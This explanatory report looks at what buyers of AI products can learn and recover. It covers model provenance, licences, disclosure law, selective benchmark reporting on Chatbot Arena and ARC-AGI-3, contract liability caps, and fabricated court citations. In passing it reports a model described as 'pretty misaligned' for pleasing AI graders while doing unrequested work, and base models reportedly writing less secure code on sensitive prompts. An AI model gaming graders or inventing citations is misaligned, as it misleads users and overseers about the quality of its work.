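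A product can also inherit faults from its base model. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This does not show that Composer 2 has the same fault, and Cursor's training may have removed some of Kimi's weaknesses or added new ones. But a customer who knew the base model could test for its known problems. The same applies to American models, since later training can leave any base model's flaws in place.

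The committees accept that running the model in the United States, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. But where the model runs does not change how it behaves.

Knowing a model's origin also helps a buyer see who is likely to answer for a failure. Moonshot trained the base model, Fireworks hosted it, and Anysphere trained it further and sold the product. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 excludes the developer's liability for any claim connected with the software. A business that loses money because of a fault in the base model would therefore have to seek compensation mainly from Anysphere, whose brand is on the product and whose terms the business accepted. If the seller is a small company with few assets, the buyer would benefit from knowing before signing that no larger developer has accepted liability.

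### Licences that require a label

Kimi K2's licence is a standard open-source licence with one added condition. If a product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month, the company must prominently display "Kimi K2" on the product's interface. A post on Hacker News quotes the same clause for K2.5, with the name updated. Anysphere announced in late 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, well above the revenue threshold.

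VentureBeat says Cursor may not have originally met this requirement. Moonshot's statement makes a dispute unlikely, because a developer can waive its own condition or agree on different terms. The two companies have not published their terms. Customers gain little from such a clause because they are not parties to the licence and generally cannot enforce it.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 still requires large companies to display the model's name, unless they use the model through Moonshot's official products or a certified hosting partner. A company in Cursor's position could therefore avoid having to name the model to its users by choosing a certified host. The terms are stricter for companies that sell access to the model itself, which need a separate agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

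Meta's Llama licences require a company of any size to display the words "Built with Llama", but let it put them in the product documentation, where few customers will look. The widely used MIT and Apache licences require anyone who passes on a copy of the software to include the copyright notice. A company that only lets customers use a model over the internet gives them no copy, so it can usually comply without telling them anything.

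### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to give this documentation to companies that want to build the models into their own AI systems. It covers the model's intended tasks, design, size and licence, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. But the Act does not require a company that builds, for example, a customer service product on a proprietary model to pass the documentation on to its own customers.

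The Act exempts many models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. This complicates a case like Composer 2, because it is debatable whether a licence with an added condition, like Kimi's, qualifies as free and open-source.

A company can also become a model provider by modifying someone else's model. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. By Robinson's account, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot, or about nine times the threshold. Cursor gave that figure to show that Composer 2 was its own work, but it would also make Cursor responsible for documenting its changes. Cursor might reply that the rules don't apply because Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model.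 Sanger told Bloomberg that the model could not write poems or help with taxes.

One part of the Act could help the final customer find out whose model is inside a product. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, even if their model is open source, and in its template for the summary the Commission asks those who modified an earlier model to name it. A customer would still have to know that the summary exists and look for it.

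### When leaving something out is misleading

Consumer law is broader but less certain. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader may not leave out material information that an average consumer needs if the omission is likely to change the consumer's decision. This rule protects the final customer directly, but only when they buy for private purposes, so it doesn't cover a programmer who buys Cursor for work. A separate EU directive protects businesses from deceptive advertising but has no comparable rule on omissions.

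In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat an omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The agency has a stronger case against a half-truth than against silence. Cursor's launch post could arguably count as a half-truth, because it discussed the model's training and credited the gains to Cursor's work without mentioning Kimi. Cursor could answer that the post disclosed the continued pretraining and that most customers choose a programming tool for its results and price. The base model might not matter to a hobbyist, but it might have led a defence contractor to reject the product. In the portions of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

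Business buyers can improve their legal position by asking the seller in writing which base model its product uses. Even where a seller may lawfully leave this out of its advertising, it takes a much greater legal risk if it answers the question falsely.

US officials are considering a more direct rule. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a plan to make companies list on their websites the Chinese models they use. Final customers could read such a notice, but it would not cover models from other countries. Reuters could not establish whether the plan was gaining support. The House committees recommend a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product.

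### What developers disclose by choice

Developers themselves vary widely in how much they reveal. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies for the Foundation Model Transparency Index on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, including how those models are built and used. The average was 37 in October 2023, when Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues assessed ten companies, and rose to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) put it at 40. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power.

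The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta, which they had scored before, fell from 60 to 31, but the new indicators affected its score too. Differences within a single year are easier to interpret. Stanford University (2025) reports that the 13 companies formed three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and that IBM came first, so a company that sells AI commercially can evidently score high.

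The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than the other nine in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, earning about five times as many points on average on questions about how they built their models. Business customers may be getting more information because they ask for it before they buy, but with only four companies in the group, IBM's high score could account for much of the gap. The index is also of limited use to Cursor's customers because it covers neither Cursor nor Moonshot.

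## What do published performance scores leave out?

Companies that reveal little about how they built a model still publish its test scores, usually on the day they release it. Many buyers rely on these scores because they can't easily measure quality themselves. But a correct score can still mislead a buyer if the developer picked the best of several results or ran the test in a setup the buyer won't use. In 2025, researchers documented developers picking their best results on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. In November 2026, the same OpenAI model scored 70.3% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in one setup and 100% in another.

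### How Chatbot Arena ranked models

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site combines the votes with the Bradley-Terry model, a method that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, so that:

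*chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)*

A model with a strength of 3 would beat a model with a strength of 1 in 75% of votes. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. A lead of 100 points means voters would prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time. The method gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. It can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, if a chain of shared opponents connects them.

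The method assumes that the votes behind each score are an unbiased sample. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that private testing broke this assumption. The study covers 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Some providers put several unreleased variants of a model on the site under false names, saw how each scored, and could then publish only the best.

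From January to March 2025, the researchers traced 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta tested its 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Amazon was the other heavy user of private testing, while the startup Reka had one variant and academic laboratories had none. Meta also tested 16 variants on the site's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies. They began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to voters less often than proprietary ones.

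### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Their scores will differ because each variant is tested with different visitors, prompts and opponents. The average will be about right, but the highest score will probably be too high because that variant was lucky.

If the errors follow a bell curve, it is possible to calculate how much luck adds. The chance that all ten scores fall below a given value is the chance that one score does, raised to the tenth power. That gives the full range of outcomes for the highest score, and their average is:

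*expected best score of ten = true score + 1.54 × standard deviation of the error*

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of variants. The last column assumes a standard deviation of 11 points, roughly what the site's margins of error implied for one model that Singh and colleagues submitted.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true score | In Arena points |
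|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit on private testing would have to be low to make much difference.

The same calculation applies to any test whose results vary by chance. Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of coding tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs. A developer that runs the test ten times and reports the best result can expect to publish 83%. A rival that runs the test once, with a model that averages 82%, will rank lower about two times in three.

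Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger gain on Chatbot Arena. Their summary reports about 100 points from ten variants, but their main text reports about 50 points from twenty. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't rest on the same assumptions. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second. Random error of 11 points can't explain either, so the variants would also have to differ in quality, and a developer that picked the highest score would be selecting for quality as well as luck.

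In March 2025 the researchers also ran an experiment on the site itself, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A 17-point gap between identical models is an ordinary result of chance, but it was enough to change their places in the ranking. The researchers can't tell from this experiment how much Meta gained, because they never saw the scores of its 27 variants.

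### The operators' reply

The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They calculated that a provider testing 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes. That is less than the 25 points in the table because random error shrinks as votes accumulate.

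The operators added that the gain disappears as new visitors vote. If a score starts out 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, and the site pools those votes with 9,000 new ones, the excess falls to 1.7 points. This is a good answer to the claim that the ranking stays wrong for long, but the score could still be too high on launch day, when the developer announces it and many buyers see it for the first time.

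On fairness, LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It also defended testing unreleased models, arguing that a good test should help developers find their best model.

That defence works only if customers get the model that was tested. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in the ranking, and users wondered why it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was different from the one users had.

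The defence also assumes that voters on the site want what buyers want. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and comparing each with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The Arena data made the model better at pleasing a certain kind of judge, but not more knowledgeable. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

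LMArena objected that another language model had judged these comparisons, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained its models this way. But the researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data, which gave them plenty of material to do so.

The site, now called Arena, has since adopted some of the critics' recommendations. Under the April 2026 rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena labels a model's pre-release score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also publishes a list of retired models. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the provider can't stop it from publishing the score. A provider that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking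 if the provider breaks that commitment.

Arena's rules still let providers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't like. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every result and limit each provider to about three private variants at a time. The rules require neither, so a buyer can't tell from a new model's score whether the model was the only variant the developer tested or the best of 27.

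### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recorded 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with its standard setup. ARC Prize published both scores. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) mentions the special setup alongside the 100%. The headline of TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) gives only the higher score.

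The two setups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task and controls what information it retains. With the standard harness, the model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller set of results for an earlier version of the model.

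| Effort setting | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 percentage points to the score with the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapted one. The adapted harness was also cheaper at every setting, because the model did not have to work out the game again after each move. A buyer who saw only the standard results might pay for a higher effort setting when changing the software would help far more.

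OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company reported that preserving the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argued that the higher score was closer to what its customers experience, because ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already use both settings. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

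The standard score helps a buyer compare models under equal conditions. The adapted score is a better guide for a customer who will run OpenAI's model with the settings OpenAI recommends, but a customer whose software discards the model's reasoning between requests may get results closer to the standard score.

The scores can mislead when a buyer compares one company's result on an adapted harness with another's on the standard one. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness and 30.16% with the standard one. Opus 5 trails GPT-6 Astra by 33 points if both use the standard harness, and by 70 if only Astra uses an adapted one. The gap disappears if both use a harness that suits them. Strands Agents is reporting on its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both models played the same games.

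OpenAI selectively emphasized the higher score but did not keep the lower one secret. The opening of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" the test with 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published both scores the same day, so a careful reader could find the lower one. ARC Prize has since decided to report and label both results for the models it tests. Regulators can act against false accuracy claims, but a true score from a favourable setup is harder to challenge.

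### What launch announcements leave out

Developers also choose which tests to feature. Mowshowitz describes the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 as "somewhat selected", although readers could click through to the rest. Some charts included only OpenAI's models, and another compared GPT-6.2 with Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, where Fable looked extremely expensive. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable led at that setting but tied with its rivals at the next lower one. A buyer who saw only the results at maximum effort would overestimate both how much better Fable was and how much they would have to spend to use it.

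Providers sometimes leave out an entire test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by economically valuable work, so the result would have been relevant to its claims. The company may have been hiding a poor score, or it may have considered the test out of date.

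These examples can't show how often developers leave out bad results. To measure that, a study would have to compare the tests a company ran with those it published, and usually only the company knows which tests it ran. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly.

Even a complete set of scores can miss what users care about. Mowshowitz found that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative despite its high scores, because the model often misunderstood what people wanted. It seemed very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. Mowshowitz called it "pretty misaligned", yet it scored four times the previous best on an alignment test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and protected personal data. Both assessments could be right,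 since a model can handle data carefully and still do work nobody requested.

Buyers also need to know how much results vary between runs, which a single percentage doesn't show. Suppose two models each complete 90% of a company's tasks. One always fails the same tenth, so the company can learn to give those tasks to a person. The other fails at random, so any task might go wrong. If the company repeats each task three times, the first model succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and the second on about 73%. Developers could report this variation at little extra cost by publishing the results of several runs, along with the cost per task.

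### Terms that restrict testing

Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps, but they need the provider's permission to use its models. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited platform abuse, which often included bypassing a model's safety guardrails. The paper concludes that this would bar outsiders from testing how easily the guardrails fail.

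Providers also limit what researchers can do with a model's output. Anthropic did not allow customers to build systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so researchers might be unsure whether they could measure how accurately Claude recognises emotions in text. OpenAI required its approval for uses related to national security or intelligence, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to apply for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restricted passing off a chatbot as a person, which could rule out some psychology experiments.

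The comparison mentions benchmarking only in passing. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies developing their own AI systems may find it difficult to benchmark against OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without breaching the providers' terms. This is weak evidence for a general ban on publishing test results, and providers seem to tolerate most outside tests of these models, given how many there are.

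Providers have good reason to forbid attacks on their guardrails, since a criminal and a researcher may send the same prompts. But when the terms are vague, researchers depend on the provider's goodwill and have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to embarrass it. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers or measure how often companies enforce their terms, so the size of this effect is unknown. They propose a standard addendum to the terms that would allow genuine research under ethical oversight.

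### What independent testers can and cannot supply

An independent tester can run every model under the same conditions, repeat the runs, publish the costs and report results that a developer would prefer to leave out. ARC Prize did most of this for GPT-6 Astra. But a tester sees only the models it receives, so it can't know how many variants the developer rejected or guarantee that customers will later get the same model and settings.

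Testers also need money, and the companies they test are obvious customers. In September 2025, Arena started selling detailed analyses of its users' feedback to model developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). When it announced the investment, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI.

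None of this shows that paying customers rank higher, and Arena would lose much of its value if buyers stopped trusting its rankings. It has published the code that calculates them and some of the votes, so outsiders can check its work except for the votes it keeps private. Arena also shares conversations with the providers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. The providers could use these conversations to train their models to appeal to Arena's voters.

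Buyers cannot learn from any public test how often a model will fail at their own work. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and defined goals, unlike much of the real world. Chatbot Arena's visitors were often software developers, and when the 2025 study was done, the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long contracts and reports. An insurer that wants a model to process claims would learn more by testing it on old claims with known correct outcomes.

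Even then, the insurer would need a fairly large sample. If the model got 20 of 200 claims wrong, its true error rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. That may be enough to reject the model if it needs to be right 99% of the time. To reliably distinguish a model that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, the insurer would need to test each model on about 3,200 claims, or fewer if it gave both the same claims. A large insurer has that many old claims, but a small business choosing a model because it scores two points higher usually has no practical way to check whether that lead applies to its own work.

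## Who pays under the contract when the output is wrong?

Businesses can't tell in advance how often a model will fail, and standard contracts offer them very little compensation when it does. Providers decline to guarantee that output is accurate, make checking it the customer's job, and limit what they would owe if an error still did damage. Many do, however, promise to cover business customers against copyright claims.

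### What customers agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users in the United States, put any use of the output at the user's "sole risk". Users must check an answer's accuracy before using or sharing it. They may not use output about a person to make important decisions about that person, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any output without independently confirming it, and warn that a wrong answer can look right because it is detailed.

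Business customers accept similar duties. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business must decide whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it, and warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. In the same agreement, OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, a promise Anthropic's terms don't include. This could help a customer if a documented feature didn't work, but a wrong answer from a working model would probably not breach the promise.

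The duty to check applies even to products that OpenAI designed for professionals. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify its information and not to rely mainly on its output when making decisions about a patient. They describe ChatGPT for Financial Services as "for informational purposes only".

These warnings are reasonable, since every model makes mistakes, but they also help protect the provider in court. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policies to prohibit tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, though ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), the lawyer Brenda Leong interprets the change as an attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Someone who relied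 on the draft alone would be breaking OpenAI's rules, which would make it harder to blame OpenAI. Another lawyer, Oliver Roberts, thought it unclear whether the wording would be enough to protect the company.

### How much a provider could owe

Suppose an online shop pays $500 a month to use Claude to set its prices, and a misplaced decimal point costs it $80,000 in profit before anyone notices. Anthropic never promised accurate output, so the shop may have no claim for breach of contract. Even if it does, the terms exclude lost profits. If an arbitrator decided the loss was of some other kind, the liability cap would limit compensation to the $6,000 in fees the shop paid over the previous 12 months.

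The losses a contract excludes often matter more than its cap on liability. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for business customers, notes that technology contracts typically exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, the harms a faulty AI agent is most likely to cause. Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* finds that every major provider of AI to businesses excludes consequential losses, and that the typical cap is 12 months' fees. Smaller vendors do much the same. State of AI, a reference site, cites a March 2025 analysis by TermScout and Stanford CodeX in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability.

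Caps for individuals are usually based on fees too, with a small minimum. The table's entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come from their terms, and the figure for Google comes from an April 2026 comparison by Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents owe their users.

| Service | Liability cap, whichever is greater | Most that a customer paying $20 a month could recover after a year |
|---|---|---|
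| ChatGPT | 12 months' fees or $100 | $240 |
| Gemini | 12 months' fees or $200 | $240 |
| Claude | 6 months' fees or $100 | $120 |

Anthropic's consumer terms exclude both direct and indirect damages, so their cap on liability matters only where the law doesn't allow such a broad exclusion. The terms also require users to indemnify Anthropic against claims that arise from their use of the service. OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations.

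A user may not find a small loss worth claiming. OpenAI's consumer terms require individual arbitration for most disputes, unless the user opts out within 30 days, and prohibit class actions. Someone who lost $150 because of a bad answer could still go to small claims court, but could not join a class action with thousands of others who had lost similar amounts.

OpenAI's business agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer who proved that OpenAI had deliberately overstated token counts or substituted a cheaper model could argue that the cap did not apply, but OpenAI holds most of the evidence the customer would need. Under the same agreement, customers pay for usage "calculated by OpenAI" and have 30 days to dispute an invoice.

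Liability caps have a commercial justification. A provider that charges 50 cents for a task can't accept unlimited liability without raising its prices, and customers with little at stake would then pay to insure those with a lot at stake. The cap in Anthropic's business terms also applies to most of what the customer could owe Anthropic.

Large customers can try to negotiate better terms. Clifford Chance suggests higher liability caps, AI-specific warranties and wider indemnities for expensive or custom-built systems, but accepts that these may not be available for standard products. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) reports that AI-specific provisions are rare in a set of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Many of those agreements may have little to do with AI, so the finding doesn't show what happens when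 a company negotiates directly with a model provider.

### Six services' terms for European consumers

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of what individual users agree to, examined the terms that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat offered consumers in the EU on 6 November 2025. The researchers drew up 59 questions, such as whether the provider promised any level of quality and who was liable for the output. Two people answered the questions for each service, reading 21 documents in all. In 57 cases only one of them had recorded a piece of information, and in 29 they recorded different answers. They settled these differences by rereading the text with a colleague who had experience of legal terms.

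All six services made users responsible and liable for the output, including when someone else complained about it, and none explained how users could control what the model produced. None promised any level of accuracy, performance or stability, or clearly described the features a customer was paying for. All reserved the right to change the service without notice. Paying customers received no stronger assurances than free users.

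Five of the six providers' terms stated that the service was supplied "as is". Google's terms for EU consumers did not, although Loyal Agents reports that its general terms do. DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, and the researchers conclude that a European customer would have to bring a claim in China. The other five accepted that the consumer's local law applied, but several limited their disclaimers with phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law", and few customers would know what the law permits.

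Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The Directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes limits on a consumer's rights when the seller performs inadequately. Pandit and colleagues argue that the services' terms may fall into this category because they make users responsible for output that depends largely on a model only the provider controls. They call DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law unfair and the other practices potentially unfair.

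The study is strong evidence of what the terms contained, but weaker evidence of what customers could recover. A court may refuse to enforce a disclaimer, and the researchers didn't examine advertising, which can also affect a consumer's rights. They go too far in concluding that providers are declaring their services unfit for any purpose. A company can decline to guarantee a result without admitting that the product fails, and the researchers acknowledge that warranty disclaimers are probably widespread in other online services.

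### What a failed task costs

The cost of failure includes the occasional disaster, but customers also pay to check good output and repeat failed attempts, even when they catch every mistake.

Suppose an AI system attempts a task for $0.50 and succeeds 80% of the time. The customer spends $2 checking each attempt, and the check catches 90% of failures without rejecting any good work. The customer repeats the attempts that fail the check. A failure that the check misses costs $20.

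Of every 100 attempts, 80 succeed, the check catches 18 failures and misses two. The customer therefore accepts 82 results, and the average cost is:

*cost per finished task = (attempt + check + chance of a missed failure × its cost) ÷ chance that the customer accepts the result*

That comes to (0.50 + 2.00 + 0.02 × 20) ÷ 0.82, or about $3.54. The table shows what happens if the provider raises the model's success rate to 90%.

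| Cost per finished task | 80% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the provider | $0.61 | $0.55 |
| Checking | $2.44 | $2.20 |
| Missed failures | $0.49 | $0.22 |
| Total cost to the user | $3.54 | $2.97 |

The provider receives about a sixth of what the task costs the user. At 80% success, 11 of its 61 cents come from repeated attempts. The better model saves the user 57 cents per task and reduces the provider's revenue by six cents. The provider also spends less on computing because it runs fewer attempts, but it loses whatever profit it made on the extra ones.

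The provider can gain from the improvement if it raises its price or wins customers. A user who kept checking would be no worse off paying up to $1.02 per attempt for the better model, about twice the old price. But the user would have to believe that the success rate had risen, which is hard to establish from a published test score, so the provider may not be able to charge for the improvement.

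The example also shows that following the contract's instruction to check the output can cost a customer more than ignoring it. At 80% success, checking is worth the money, because accepting every result unchecked would cost an average of $4.50 per task. At 90%, skipping the check would reduce the average cost from $2.97 to $2.50, even though one result in ten would be wrong. If a missed failure cost $200 instead of $20, checking would be worthwhile at either success rate.

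### Who can prevent failures most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, pay for the harm. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

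Both the provider and the customer can prevent AI failures, so making one of them pay the whole cost weakens the other's incentive to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If sellers owe nothing for accidents, they still take proper care if customers can see how risky each seller's product is, because customers will pay more for a safer one. If customers know only the average risk, a seller gains nothing from being more careful than its rivals. If sellers must pay for every accident, customers have too little reason to be careful. Shavell showed that both sides take proper care if the seller is liable except when the customer has been careless.

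Liability would reverse the provider's incentive in the example. If the provider had to pay $20 for each missed failure, it would keep an average of 12 cents per task at 80% success and 33 cents at 90%, before computing costs. The improvement would earn it 21 cents per task instead of losing it six. But a customer sure of compensation would have no reason to spend $2 on checking, and without checks the provider would owe an average of $4 on every 50-cent task at 80% success. If the provider had to pay only when the customer had made a reasonable check, checking would still be cheaper for the customer, at $3.05 per task instead of $4.50 without it.

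There is a good case that the provider is often the least-cost avoider, because it chooses the training data, the model and the default settings, and can correct a fault once for everybody. In the example, raising the success rate to 90% would save customers $5.7 million over ten million tasks. An improvement that cost $2 million would be well worth making, but the provider would have to pay for it and would also lose about $600,000 in revenue, unless it could raise its price or attract more work. A provider can also notice patterns across many users that no single customer would see. It can learn less from business customers' content, because OpenAI needs permission under its business agreement to use that content to improve its services, and Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on it. Both companies can still test their models on tasks of their own.

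The customer knows what the output is for, and the provider usually doesn't. The same paragraph about tax might settle an argument between friends or go into a company's accounts. Only the customer knows whether an error would cost $20 or $2 million, and whether a test, a colleague or an old record could catch it. A provider that was liable for every use might refuse risky requests that careful customers could handle safely, or raise prices for all customers to cover the mistakes of a few.

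*AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposes that when a supplier uses AI to produce work for a business client, each party should bear the risks it controls. For software, the supplier would be responsible for a security flaw in the code it delivered, and the client for installing the code in an untested system. For a financial model, the supplier would be responsible for building it to specification, and the client for supplying bad data or skipping an agreed review. This resembles Shavell's solution, but it works best when the parties can specify in advance what the output should do, and a general-purpose chatbot has no such specification.

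### Invented citations

Court cases in which lawyers or litigants cited decisions that AI had made up are the best-documented example of who bears the consequences when AI output is wrong. Damien Charlotin's public database of these cases had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. It counts decisions rather than penalties, and some of the courts only gave a warning.

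Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of the 1,492 American cases it then contained, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts had ordered a payment in 158 of the lawyers' cases. The payments, which include fines and opponents' legal fees, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of more than $110,000. Vaquill also counted 116 cases with a professional sanction. In one, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports another recent case, in which a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

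The lawyer pays because courts hold whoever signs a document responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. The contract makes it difficult to recover the cost from the provider. Under OpenAI's terms, a lawyer ordered to pay $3,000 after relying on a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription could recover at most $240, and would probably recover nothing because OpenAI didn't promise accurate citations. The database doesn't record whether any of these lawyers tried to recover money from a provider.

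For a single court filing, the lawyer looks like the least-cost avoider. A lawyer knows that a judge will read the document and can look up each case in a few minutes. Judges have applied the same standard to specialist products. In a 2026 case involving CoCounsel, a research tool sold to lawyers, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remained "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The argument is weaker for people without a lawyer, who are the largest group in the American data. They may not know how to check a citation or have access to a legal database, but providers' standard terms give them the same duty to check.

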